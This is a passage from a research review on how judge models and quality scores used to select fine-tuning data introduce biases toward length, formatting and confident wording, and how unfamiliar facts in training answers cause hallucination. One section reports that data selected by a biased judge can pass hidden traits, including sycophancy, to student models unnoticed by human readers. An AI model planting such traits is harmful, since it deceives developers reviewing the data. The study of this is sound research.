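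Correction also made the choice of judge matter less. Across five subset sizes from 2,500 to 40,000, the gap between the best and worst judges' models averaged 2.2 points with raw grades and 1.0 with corrected ones, although the gap widened slightly at 40,000. Simply pooling the three judges' top-graded examples helped little. It scored 58.2 with Llama as the base model and 48.9 with Mistral, where random selection scored 49.3.

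DS2 can detect grades that are inconsistent among neighbouring examples, but not a bias those examples share. GPT-4o-mini gave grades of 1, 0 and 1 to three correct conversions between decimal and hexadecimal numbers. Because the three are neighbours with nearly the same grades, the method is unlikely to correct them. Those low grades may suit a developer who values complexity, but one who wants correct short answers loses three good examples. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that using a single error matrix for every example is a strong assumption, and suggest letting errors differ by group. Yang and colleagues, who used the same correction before rebuilding their low-scoring examples, describe the corrected grades as estimates rather than verified quality.

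### Training on biased answers that score highly

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge gives flawed answers high scores. They took 50 questions whose answers GPT-4o had graded highest, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to contain one of 11 biases, such as needless length, an emotional tone, an appeal to popular opinion or an irrelevant authority. If GPT-4o gave the rewritten answer less than 9 out of 10, it had to rewrite the answer again.

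They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either the clean answers or the highest-scoring biased version of each. The trained models answered 92 other questions. Their answers were graded by GPT-4o and by JudgeLM, an open model trained for grading.

| Training data | GPT-4o's average grade | JudgeLM's average grade |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
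| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

Fine-tuning on ten clean answers raised the model's GPT-4o score by 0.79 points, while fine-tuning on ten biased answers raised it by only 0.20, though GPT-4o had rated both sets excellent. High scores for the training answers therefore didn't guarantee a high score for the model trained on them.

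The experiment doesn't prove that the biased answers made a worse assistant. JudgeLM ranked the models in the opposite order, and the gap disappeared when Gao and colleagues mixed the 50 answers with 1,000 ordinary examples, which is closer to how developers train. The grades have no error bars. GPT-4o wrote the biased answers, chose them and graded the outcome, so the result may partly reflect its own preferences.

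On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of difficult knowledge questions, both judges gave higher grades to the model trained on 50 clean answers than to the one trained on 50 biased answers. On GPQA, GPT-4o with a short grading prompt gave the clean-data model 5.64 and the biased-data model 5.22, and JudgeLM gave them 4.09 and 3.56. Both tests have answer keys, but these grades are the judges' ratings, not accuracy against the keys. Gao and colleagues also didn't count how often the trained models cited false authorities or appealed to popular opinion, so we can't tell from the study whether the models learned these biases.

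### Changing only the scorer

A cleaner test keeps the model that writes the answers fixed and changes only the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write five continuations of each of many number sequences. A second copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, acted as judge. Each continuation's score was its log-probability with that instruction minus its log-probability without it, so the score measured only the bias.

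They fine-tuned the first copy on the highest-scoring continuation of each sequence, using 10,000 examples, and asked it to choose its favourite animal from a list. Its preference for cats rose by 0.90 on their scale relative to a control whose judge had no favourite. Training on the lowest-scoring continuations lowered it by 0.32. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, had a much larger effect. Using the judge's choices raised the preference by 5.47, and reversing them lowered it by 7.87.

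The numbers contain no references to animals, so a person reading the selected data would find nothing to object to. Still, the effect under SFT was small, and the setup favours transfer because the judge and student were copies of the same model and the score did not measure quality at all. The effect also varied by animal and was weakest for pandas.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports transfer between different models, using ordinary preference data. The method scores each pair of answers by how much a prompt describing a trait raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, then keeps a high-scoring subset. Every student model trained on these subsets became more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than the same model trained on a random subset. These students were also trained with direct preference optimisation,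 so the size of the effect under SFT is still unmeasured.

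## Do quality scores reward length and style?

A long answer may cover more of a question than a short one, or it may just use more words to say the same thing. If a scorer can't distinguish the two, selecting by its scores adds padded answers to the training set. Length is so easy to measure that researchers have tried selecting data by length alone.

### Training on the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared it with versions trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 graded highest by the AlpaGasus method, and on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions and preferred the longest-answer model to each of the others. The LIMA model came closest, winning 28.3% of its comparisons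 with the longest-answer model and losing 46.3%.

GPT-3.5 did not give longer examples higher grades in this pool. It gave most of the 1,000 longest examples 3.5 out of 5, one point below the AlpaGasus cut-off, so selecting by grade and selecting by length produced almost entirely different sets.

The table shows two standard benchmarks. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

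| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% | 3.74 | 586 |
| 1,000 highest-graded (AlpaGasus) | 2.69% | 3.63 | 745 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 3.95 | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 3.96 | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% | 4.18 | 1,732 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that length is not the whole cause. Training on the rewritten answers nearly doubled the win rate, even though the model's own answers got slightly shorter. LIMA's training examples are more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest, yet the model trained on LIMA lost to the one trained on those Alpaca examples. In a small human study, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-answer model to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgements.

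They also compared answers of similar length. When they stopped the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, GPT-4 still preferred the longest-answer model. This test disadvantages the rivals, because a model that can't stop where it normally would is likely to add filler. A fairer version used Mistral 7B and asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs. The full-Alpaca model still lost, although its answers averaged 197 tokens and the longest-answer model's averaged 184.

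Selecting the longest answers was less reliable elsewhere. With Mistral 7B, the longest-answer model scored 5.80 on MT-Bench, below both AlpaGasus (6.06) and LIMA (6.18). Zhao and colleagues also selected from Evol-Instruct, a pool of 70,000 examples that they consider better than Alpaca. Training on the 1,000 highest-graded examples gave a win rate of 4.32%, compared with 4.09% for the 1,000 longest, although GPT-4 slightly preferred the longest-answer model in direct comparisons. Selecting by length may work best as a way to avoid the very short answers in a weak pool.

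The comparison with AlpaGasus matched the training sets by number of examples, not tokens, so the model trained on the longest answers had more text to learn from.

### Comparing at equal token budgets

Necula and colleagues removed that advantage. They tested four simple measures: the total length of the example, the response ratio (answer tokens divided by prompt tokens), semantic density (the average rarity of the answer's words) and alignment (the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the answer). They sorted the examples by each measure, split them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each third.

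They did this with two base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two collections of language-processing tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN, for a total of 48 runs. They measured perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the models' answers to 100 held-out prompts. They instructed it not to reward length or polish that the task didn't require.

The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Training on the top third of examples by this measure gave lower perplexity than training on either of the other thirds, by a wider margin than for any other measure. Alignment looked nearly as good on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle third by alignment gave the best model.

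Overlap between high response ratios and high alignment scores explains much of this. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the top third for alignment. On FLAN, 20.0% of such examples were in the top third and 49.2% were in the middle third.

Necula and colleagues checked this with another 24 runs. When they removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest by alignment, FLAN's middle third lost its advantage. The results barely changed when they instead removed the best-aligned examples and sorted the rest by response ratio. Alignment's apparent benefit therefore came partly from selecting examples with high response ratios.

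FLAN's answer-heavy examples are mostly short. In the top third by response ratio, the median answer has 24.5 tokens and the median prompt has 44, compared with 3 and 113.5 in the other two thirds. A typical high-ratio example asks for a positive restaurant review, while a low-ratio one gives the review and asks whether it is positive. By total length, 85.5% of the highest-ratio examples fall in the shortest third.

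The token budget also counts prompts. Going by the medians, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in FLAN's top third and under 3% in the rest, so for the same budget, the top third has more than ten times as much text to imitate. The result is good evidence against filling a budget with one-word labels, but it gives little guidance on whether a chat answer should have 200 tokens or 600.

Each run also used a single random seed and a 10% sample of the data, so the results show only early training. The judge's grades barely differed between the thirds, and their confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the evidence comes mostly from perplexity. If perplexity is averaged over answer tokens, as it usually is, longer answers dominate the average, which would favour a model trained on longer answers.

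### What judges and reward models prefer

Newer measurements show that model judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. Early studies found that judges did favour them, and researchers often repeat this as a general rule.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests whether judges can tell padding from real completeness. For 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was meant to add no new facts. Another 25 pairs each matched a full answer of about 485 words with a version cut to about 40% of that length. A judge that rewards only length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that rewards quality would choose it only in the second.

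Another set of pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Preferences in the table range from −1 (always the shorter or plain answer) to +1 (always the longer or formatted one).

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padding pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
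| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges recognised a complete answer. Three also favoured padding, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

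Four of the five judges favoured formatting more strongly than length. Some of the preference for formatting may be reasonable, since it was strongest for maths and factual questions, where structure helps, and weakest for creative writing. But when two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs, they chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

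Reward models also differ in whether they favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer and two versions of a correct one, a short version averaging 171 words and a long version averaging 477. The oldest model, a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect answers were similar in length. It usually chose correctly when the correct answer was the long version, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

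A simple correlation between reward and length would not have revealed this. Across a mixed set of prompts, that correlation was still positive, at 0.27, for Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the overcorrected models. Rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

Judges can also favour detail itself. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose between two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with human choices 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of similar length, the gap was still 44.6 points, so correcting for length leaves much of the preference for detail in place. The judges largely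 ignored the images, so the gap may be smaller when a judge can check an answer from the text.

Judges also have preferences that word counts don't capture. Lai and colleagues searched for hidden biases and found 48 traits that misled a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 that misled the 7-billion version and 19 that misled the 14-billion version. The traits did the most damage in maths, where the judges had initially made the fewest mistakes.

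Other scorers that developers use on training data also differ in whether they favor longer examples. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui et al., 2026) reports that DEITA's quality scorer gives higher scores to shorter examples, even though ChatGPT produced the scorer's training labels by adding depth and detail. *ProDS* (2025) reports that IFD selects longer answers from Alpaca than the ProDS method does, and that on one test set the answers GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than those it rejected.

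*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines the practice of selecting reasoning data by keeping the answers to which a model gives the highest average log-probability. The kept answers averaged about 9,800 tokens and the dropped ones about 15,400, even though longer answers scored higher, other things equal. The score depended much more on the length of each reasoning step, and answers with long steps dominated the selection. An apparent preference for short answers can therefore result from a preference for another feature, such as long steps.

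### Uniform style as a rival explanation

Selecting for length or format may help a model learn by making the answers more consistent in style, even if neither makes an answer better. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) propose in *SCAR* that answers in a consistent style are easier to learn from. They distinguish linguistic form, such as sentence structure, punctuation and layout, from surprisal, which is how unexpected the content is given the question.

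To test this, they compared three kinds of answer to the same prompts: the original human answer, a model's rewrite of it, and the model's own answer. The rewrite keeps the human's ideas but has the model's uniform form, while the model's own answer is uniform in both ideas and form. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers to prompts from LIMA. GPT-4 graded a sample of the training answers, and a larger Llama model compared the fine-tuned models' answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length.

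| Training answers | Helpfulness | Correctness | Spread of surprisal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.53 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting the human answer | 3.79 | 4.00 | 1.52 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, its own answer | 3.91 | 4.16 | 0.64 | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting the human answer | 3.75 | 3.89 | 1.19 | 3.77% |
| Llama 2 13B, its own answer | 3.29 | 3.48 | 0.38 | 6.22% |

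Llama 2 13B's own answers had the lowest grades and the most uniform surprisal, yet training on them produced a better assistant than training on GPT-3.5's higher-graded answers. In this test, uniformity predicted success better than the quality grades did. In coding, however, uniform style didn't make up for wrong code. GPT-4 graded the same model's own answers at only 1.85 for helpfulness, and training on them gave programs that worked on the first attempt 26.4% of the time, no better than training on human answers (26.6%).

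The design had no set of uniform human answers, so it cannot separate the effect of uniform style from a model judge's possible preference for model-written prose.

Li and colleagues used this idea to build a scorer, training a small network to rank a model's own answer above its rewrite of a human answer, and the rewrite above the human original, as long as both answers in a pair passed a minimum quality grade. OLMo 7B fine-tuned on 5,000 examples selected this way from a mixed pool of 320,000 had a win rate of 5.64%, compared with 3.86% for the released version trained on the whole pool. When a single model had written the whole pool, the gain over other methods was usually only one to three points.

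They also tried selecting the longest answers, which did about as well as their own scorer on a pool of synthetic general questions. They attribute this to one source in the pool, Evol-Instruct, whose answers are consistently longer, so selecting by length mostly selected that source and its style. This may explain results on pools that mix sources, but it explains less of the result from *Long Is More for Alignment*, because one model wrote all of Alpaca's answers.

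### How the preferences reach the assistant

Fine-tuning copies the mixture of answers in the selected data, so the assistant learns to write in the style the scorer prefers. Suppose a developer writes each answer in both prose and Markdown, with the same content, and keeps the version the judge picks. If the judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose preference for Markdown is +0.76, at least 76% of the kept answers would have headings and bullets. Stricter selection strengthens such a bias, as in the earlier example of answers that open with a compliment.

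Length carries over less directly from training data to a model's answers. The model trained on Alpaca's longest answers wrote about three times as much as the one trained on all of Alpaca. But LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest, and the models trained on these two sets wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 test instructions.

Filtering by quality score can also shift a model's tone. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, and their reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Filtering with such a model would remove careful wording along with bad answers, and an assistant trained on the remainder would sound more certain than it should. Longer answers also leave more room for false claims.

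### Corrections and what they cost

The easiest check for length bias is a length-matched baseline. *MADS* (2026) presents a method for selecting complex instructions, which tends to pick long prompts. The paper therefore compares the selected subset with a random one that has the same distribution of prompt lengths. Training on the random subset improved the model by 2.28% on average, against 5.10% for the selected one, so prompt length didn't account for the whole gain. Length matching also works for comparing finished models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test.

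Regression is another approach. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a model of the judge's choices that, in simplified form, looks like this:

log-odds of preferring answer a = difference in quality + c · difference in length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a model of the judge's preferences that includes a length term, then sets that term to zero. For example, if the judge prefers a new assistant to the baseline 65% of the time, the log-odds are 0.62. If length accounts for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55%. The correction brings AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those from human votes.

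A developer could adjust training scores for length by subtracting the average score of answers of similar length. But completeness often makes answers longer, so this adjustment would also remove credit for completeness.

Cui and colleagues leave the scores unchanged and correct for length when selecting examples. They group the pool by length and cap the number of examples taken from each group in proportion to the group's average length raised to a power τ. With groups averaging 200 and 800 tokens, τ = 0 gives equal caps, and τ = 0.5 gives the longer group twice the cap of the shorter one. This controls the mixture of lengths, but someone has to choose τ, and shorter examples can still score higher within each group.

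Changing the judges' instructions did not consistently reduce their preference for longer answers in Soumik's tests, which tried a rubric with five criteria, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and both together with the answers shown in both orders. With step-by-step reasoning, the preference went from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude. The rubric's criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged length.

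Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%, using twice as many calls. But it also raised Claude's preference for the longer answer to +0.14, which a developer who checked only agreement with people would have missed.

Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into a reference, then compare each answer with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. In a test with another model, the judge took about twice as long, and a large preference for detail remained.

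Fein and colleagues edited the reward models themselves. They averaged a model's internal representations of long correct answers and of concise ones, and used the difference between the averages as the direction for length. Removing that direction from every representation cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on a general benchmark. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, editing raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

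Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues explain that traits such as length and confidence are correlated, so when one is no longer rewarded, training reinforces the others more strongly.

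They examined 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Filtering only chooses among existing answers, so it probably pushes a model towards these biases less strongly than reinforcement learning does, but their experiments don't measure this effect in supervised fine-tuning. They recommend testing corrections on the answers produced after optimisation, and tracking confidence and flattery in those answers as well as length.

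## How can a highly rated answer make an assistant less truthful?

A quality score describes an answer, but the effect of training on that answer also depends on the model. An accurate, detailed and well-sourced answer may rely on facts the model hasn't learned, and fine-tuning on it then makes the model more likely to make claims it has no basis for.

One of LIMA's hand-picked examples cites a 2009 paper by Klämbt to support the claim that glial cells migrate in the brain. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) suspect that this fact is too obscure for a model to have absorbed in pretraining. A judge of quality would probably reward the citation. A model that lacks the fact will learn little about Klämbt from one example, but it can learn that answers about biology contain a surname and a year, and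 it may then supply them in other answers without knowing a real source.

The same problem arises in imitation learning when a demonstrator acts on information the learner can't see. The prompt contains the question but not what the writer knew or looked up, so the model copies the confident assertion without the knowledge behind it.

### Answering without knowing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from examples that ask for facts it doesn't know. Suppose the training data asks for the countries of 100 villages the model knows nothing about, and 60 are in France and 40 in Spain. The model can lower its loss much faster by giving France a probability of 0.6 and Spain 0.4 for any village it doesn't recognise than by memorising each answer. Since no training answer is "I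 don't know", training also pushes the probability of that reply towards zero. When a user asks about an obscure village in Portugal, the model will most likely answer France.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version of the data, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions.

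In an experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, researchers changed some of the training answers to "I don't know". When they changed the answers to questions unfamiliar to the model, it said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. When they changed the same number of answers at random, it said so about equally often whether or not the question was familiar. A developer who adds refusals without checking what the model knows may therefore get an assistant that refuses at random.

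### What new facts do to old ones

Unfamiliar facts can also damage knowledge the model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew before fine-tuning. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

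| Category | What the model does before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most likely answer is right for some sets of examples | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples, and tested it on other questions. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the Unknown examples hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the training examples, and accuracy was lower the more Unknown examples there were. With equal numbers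 of known and Unknown examples, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

A simple regression captured most of the variation across datasets and training lengths:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For the evenly mixed data, the formula gives 40.6 if the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 once it has learned them all. Both figures are too low, but the 4.2-point drop matches the measured one. When the test questions were about relations that never appeared in training, the coefficients shrank to +3.2 and −3.0, so learning where an unknown place is can make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

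The facts the model knew best weren't the best training data either. Models trained only on HighlyKnown examples reached 40.5% accuracy at the early stop, compared with 43.6% for those trained only on MaybeKnown examples, which are facts the model could only sometimes produce. Training on MaybeKnown facts helped the model produce similar facts more reliably. These results come from one model and questions with one-phrase answers, so they don't show what happens to an assistant that writes paragraphs.

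### Better answers, worse models

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested longer answers in *FLAME*. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with a search system supplying relevant text. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and had each copy write biographies of 183 other people. They scored these with FActScore, which splits a text into short factual statements and reports the percentage that a reference source supports.

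| Who wrote the biographies | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model, with retrieved text | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on the retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Even a perfect fact-checker would have chosen the retrieval-backed biographies, but the model trained on them was less accurate. It got as many facts right as the other fine-tuned model but made about two more mistakes per biography. The gap in FActScore is only 2.2 points and has no error bars. The gap was much larger with direct preference optimisation. A model trained this way to prefer the retrieval-backed biographies to its own scored 23.5, with 34.9 wrong facts per biography.

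In the same paper, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 general instructions from OpenAssistant, paired with the best volunteer answers, and it scored 44.7 on biographies. When they used answers the pretrained model had written instead, it scored 48.5. On general instructions, though, GPT-4 slightly preferred replies from the model trained on human answers. They then used the model's own answers only for prompts that call for facts and kept the human answers for the rest. The model trained on this mixture scored 49.5 on biographies and won 51.2% of comparisons with the model trained on human answers alone. All three versions scored about the same on FAVA, another set of factual prompts.

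### Harm after three passes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three passes per run on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers full of niche knowledge. As they raised the share of LFRQA in training from 10% to 100%, the proportion of true claims in the model's output fell from 56.5% to 50.2% in biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% in WildHalu, a test on entities that are often missing from Wikipedia.

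More data also means more training steps, which could have caused the decline. To check this, they split the training answers into individual claims and estimated how uncertain the pretrained model was about each. They removed the most uncertain quarter and had GPT-4o join the remaining claims into new answers. With these answers, truthfulness rose as they added data, so the unfamiliar claims were the more likely cause.

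GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether answers were true, also rated the filtered models less helpful. Adding LIMA's examples had the opposite effect. On biographies, with all of LFRQA in the mixture, it raised the helpfulness score from 15.6 to 26.3 and lowered truthfulness from 50.2% to 46.8%. GPT-4o counted detail as part of helpfulness, and models often lack the facts to supply detail accurately. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the share of correct facts in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5% when the requested length rose from 100 words to 500.

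Gekhman and colleagues found unfamiliar facts nearly harmless after 5 to 10 training passes, while Wu and colleagues found harm after three. The two tests probably measure different things. A question with a one-phrase answer fixes how much the model says, whereas in a biography the model's training determines how many claims it makes and how obscure they are. A model can learn to write in detail within a few passes, long before it memorises the details. Gekhman and colleagues also used factual accuracy to decide when to stop training, a protection that developers lack if they stop when a chat judge's scores peak.

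Fine-tuning can quickly make even one-phrase answers less accurate if the unfamiliar facts are concentrated in one type. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the details of some of these people, then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about people from that pretraining. When they replaced all the birth-year examples with ones about people the pretraining hadn't covered, the model's accuracy on the birth years of other people from the pretraining fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Keeping some familiar birth years in the mixture reduced the harm considerably, and the same pattern appeared with real facts from Wikidata. A filter that favours difficulty, as IFD does, could cause the same problem by discarding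 the familiar examples of a fact type and leaving only the unfamiliar ones.

### Why the old facts disappear

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts and tracked its accuracy on other familiar facts left out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained on familiar facts alone.

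They tried two ways to prevent the loss. One was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. The other, self-distillation, allows the model to learn new facts. It saves a copy of the model after one pass on familiar facts and adds a penalty when the model's predictions drift from the copy's:

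loss = ordinary SFT loss + KL(saved copy ‖ model)

Held-out accuracy then fell by only about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts related to those examples but not included in them. A larger Llama model judged its chat answers.

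| Training method | Preferred in chat | Accuracy on held-out facts | Fall from the peak, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

Ordinary SFT first raised accuracy by teaching the model the question format, so accuracy ended only about 2.6 points below where it began. Everyday instruction data therefore lowered accuracy much less than the data in the controlled experiment, where half of the examples were unfamiliar.

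Three explanations could account for the lost facts:

- **A copied habit.** The model learns to answer whether or not it knows, so any unfamiliar fact should do similar damage.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts take space from old ones, so damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Interference.** New facts disturb old facts with similar internal representations, so damage should depend on the similarity.

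To separate them, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but accuracy on familiar facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names and by at most 4 with a million identifiers. In a further test with 10,000 places, they replaced parts of the realistic names with random characters. The loss shrank as the names became less similar to those of real cities, from 10.3 points for full names to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1 for pure identifiers.

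They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which training on a new fact pushes on every stored fact by an amount proportional to

learning rate × effect of the new answer × similarity between the two subjects

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model a little more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. It represents the identifier so differently from Milan that learning the identifier is in Greece hardly affects where it places Milan.

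The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity and for interference, but weaker evidence against the copied habit. A model might learn to answer without knowledge only for places that look like cities, and training on the identifiers wouldn't teach it to do that. The experiment also tests only facts that the model knew beforehand. Kang and colleagues tested what happens when the model doesn't know, and found that its answers did follow the training examples. Probably both mechanisms operate, with the habit determining whether the model attempts an answer and interference making more of its attempts wrong.

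### Scores that depend on the learner

A score that accounted for what the model knows would need the model as an input, as well as the prompt and the answer. The simplest version counts the claims in an answer that the pretrained model can't produce. Since most prompts have only one answer, downweighting answers with many such claims is unlikely to be enough, and the claims themselves have to be removed or rewritten.

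Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways to do this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 OpenAssistant prompts, changing only the answers:

- FLAME's method replaces the answers to factual prompts with the model's own.
- Evidence Rewrite also starts with the model's own answers, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- UNIT-cut, a method from Wu and colleagues, removes claims to which the pretrained model gives a low probability.
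- Recall Rewrite tests each claim. GPT-5-mini writes five questions about it, and the pretrained model answers each twice. The claim stays if at least two questions draw an answer that implies it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

They asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims follow from the two columns beside them.

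| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' answers, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

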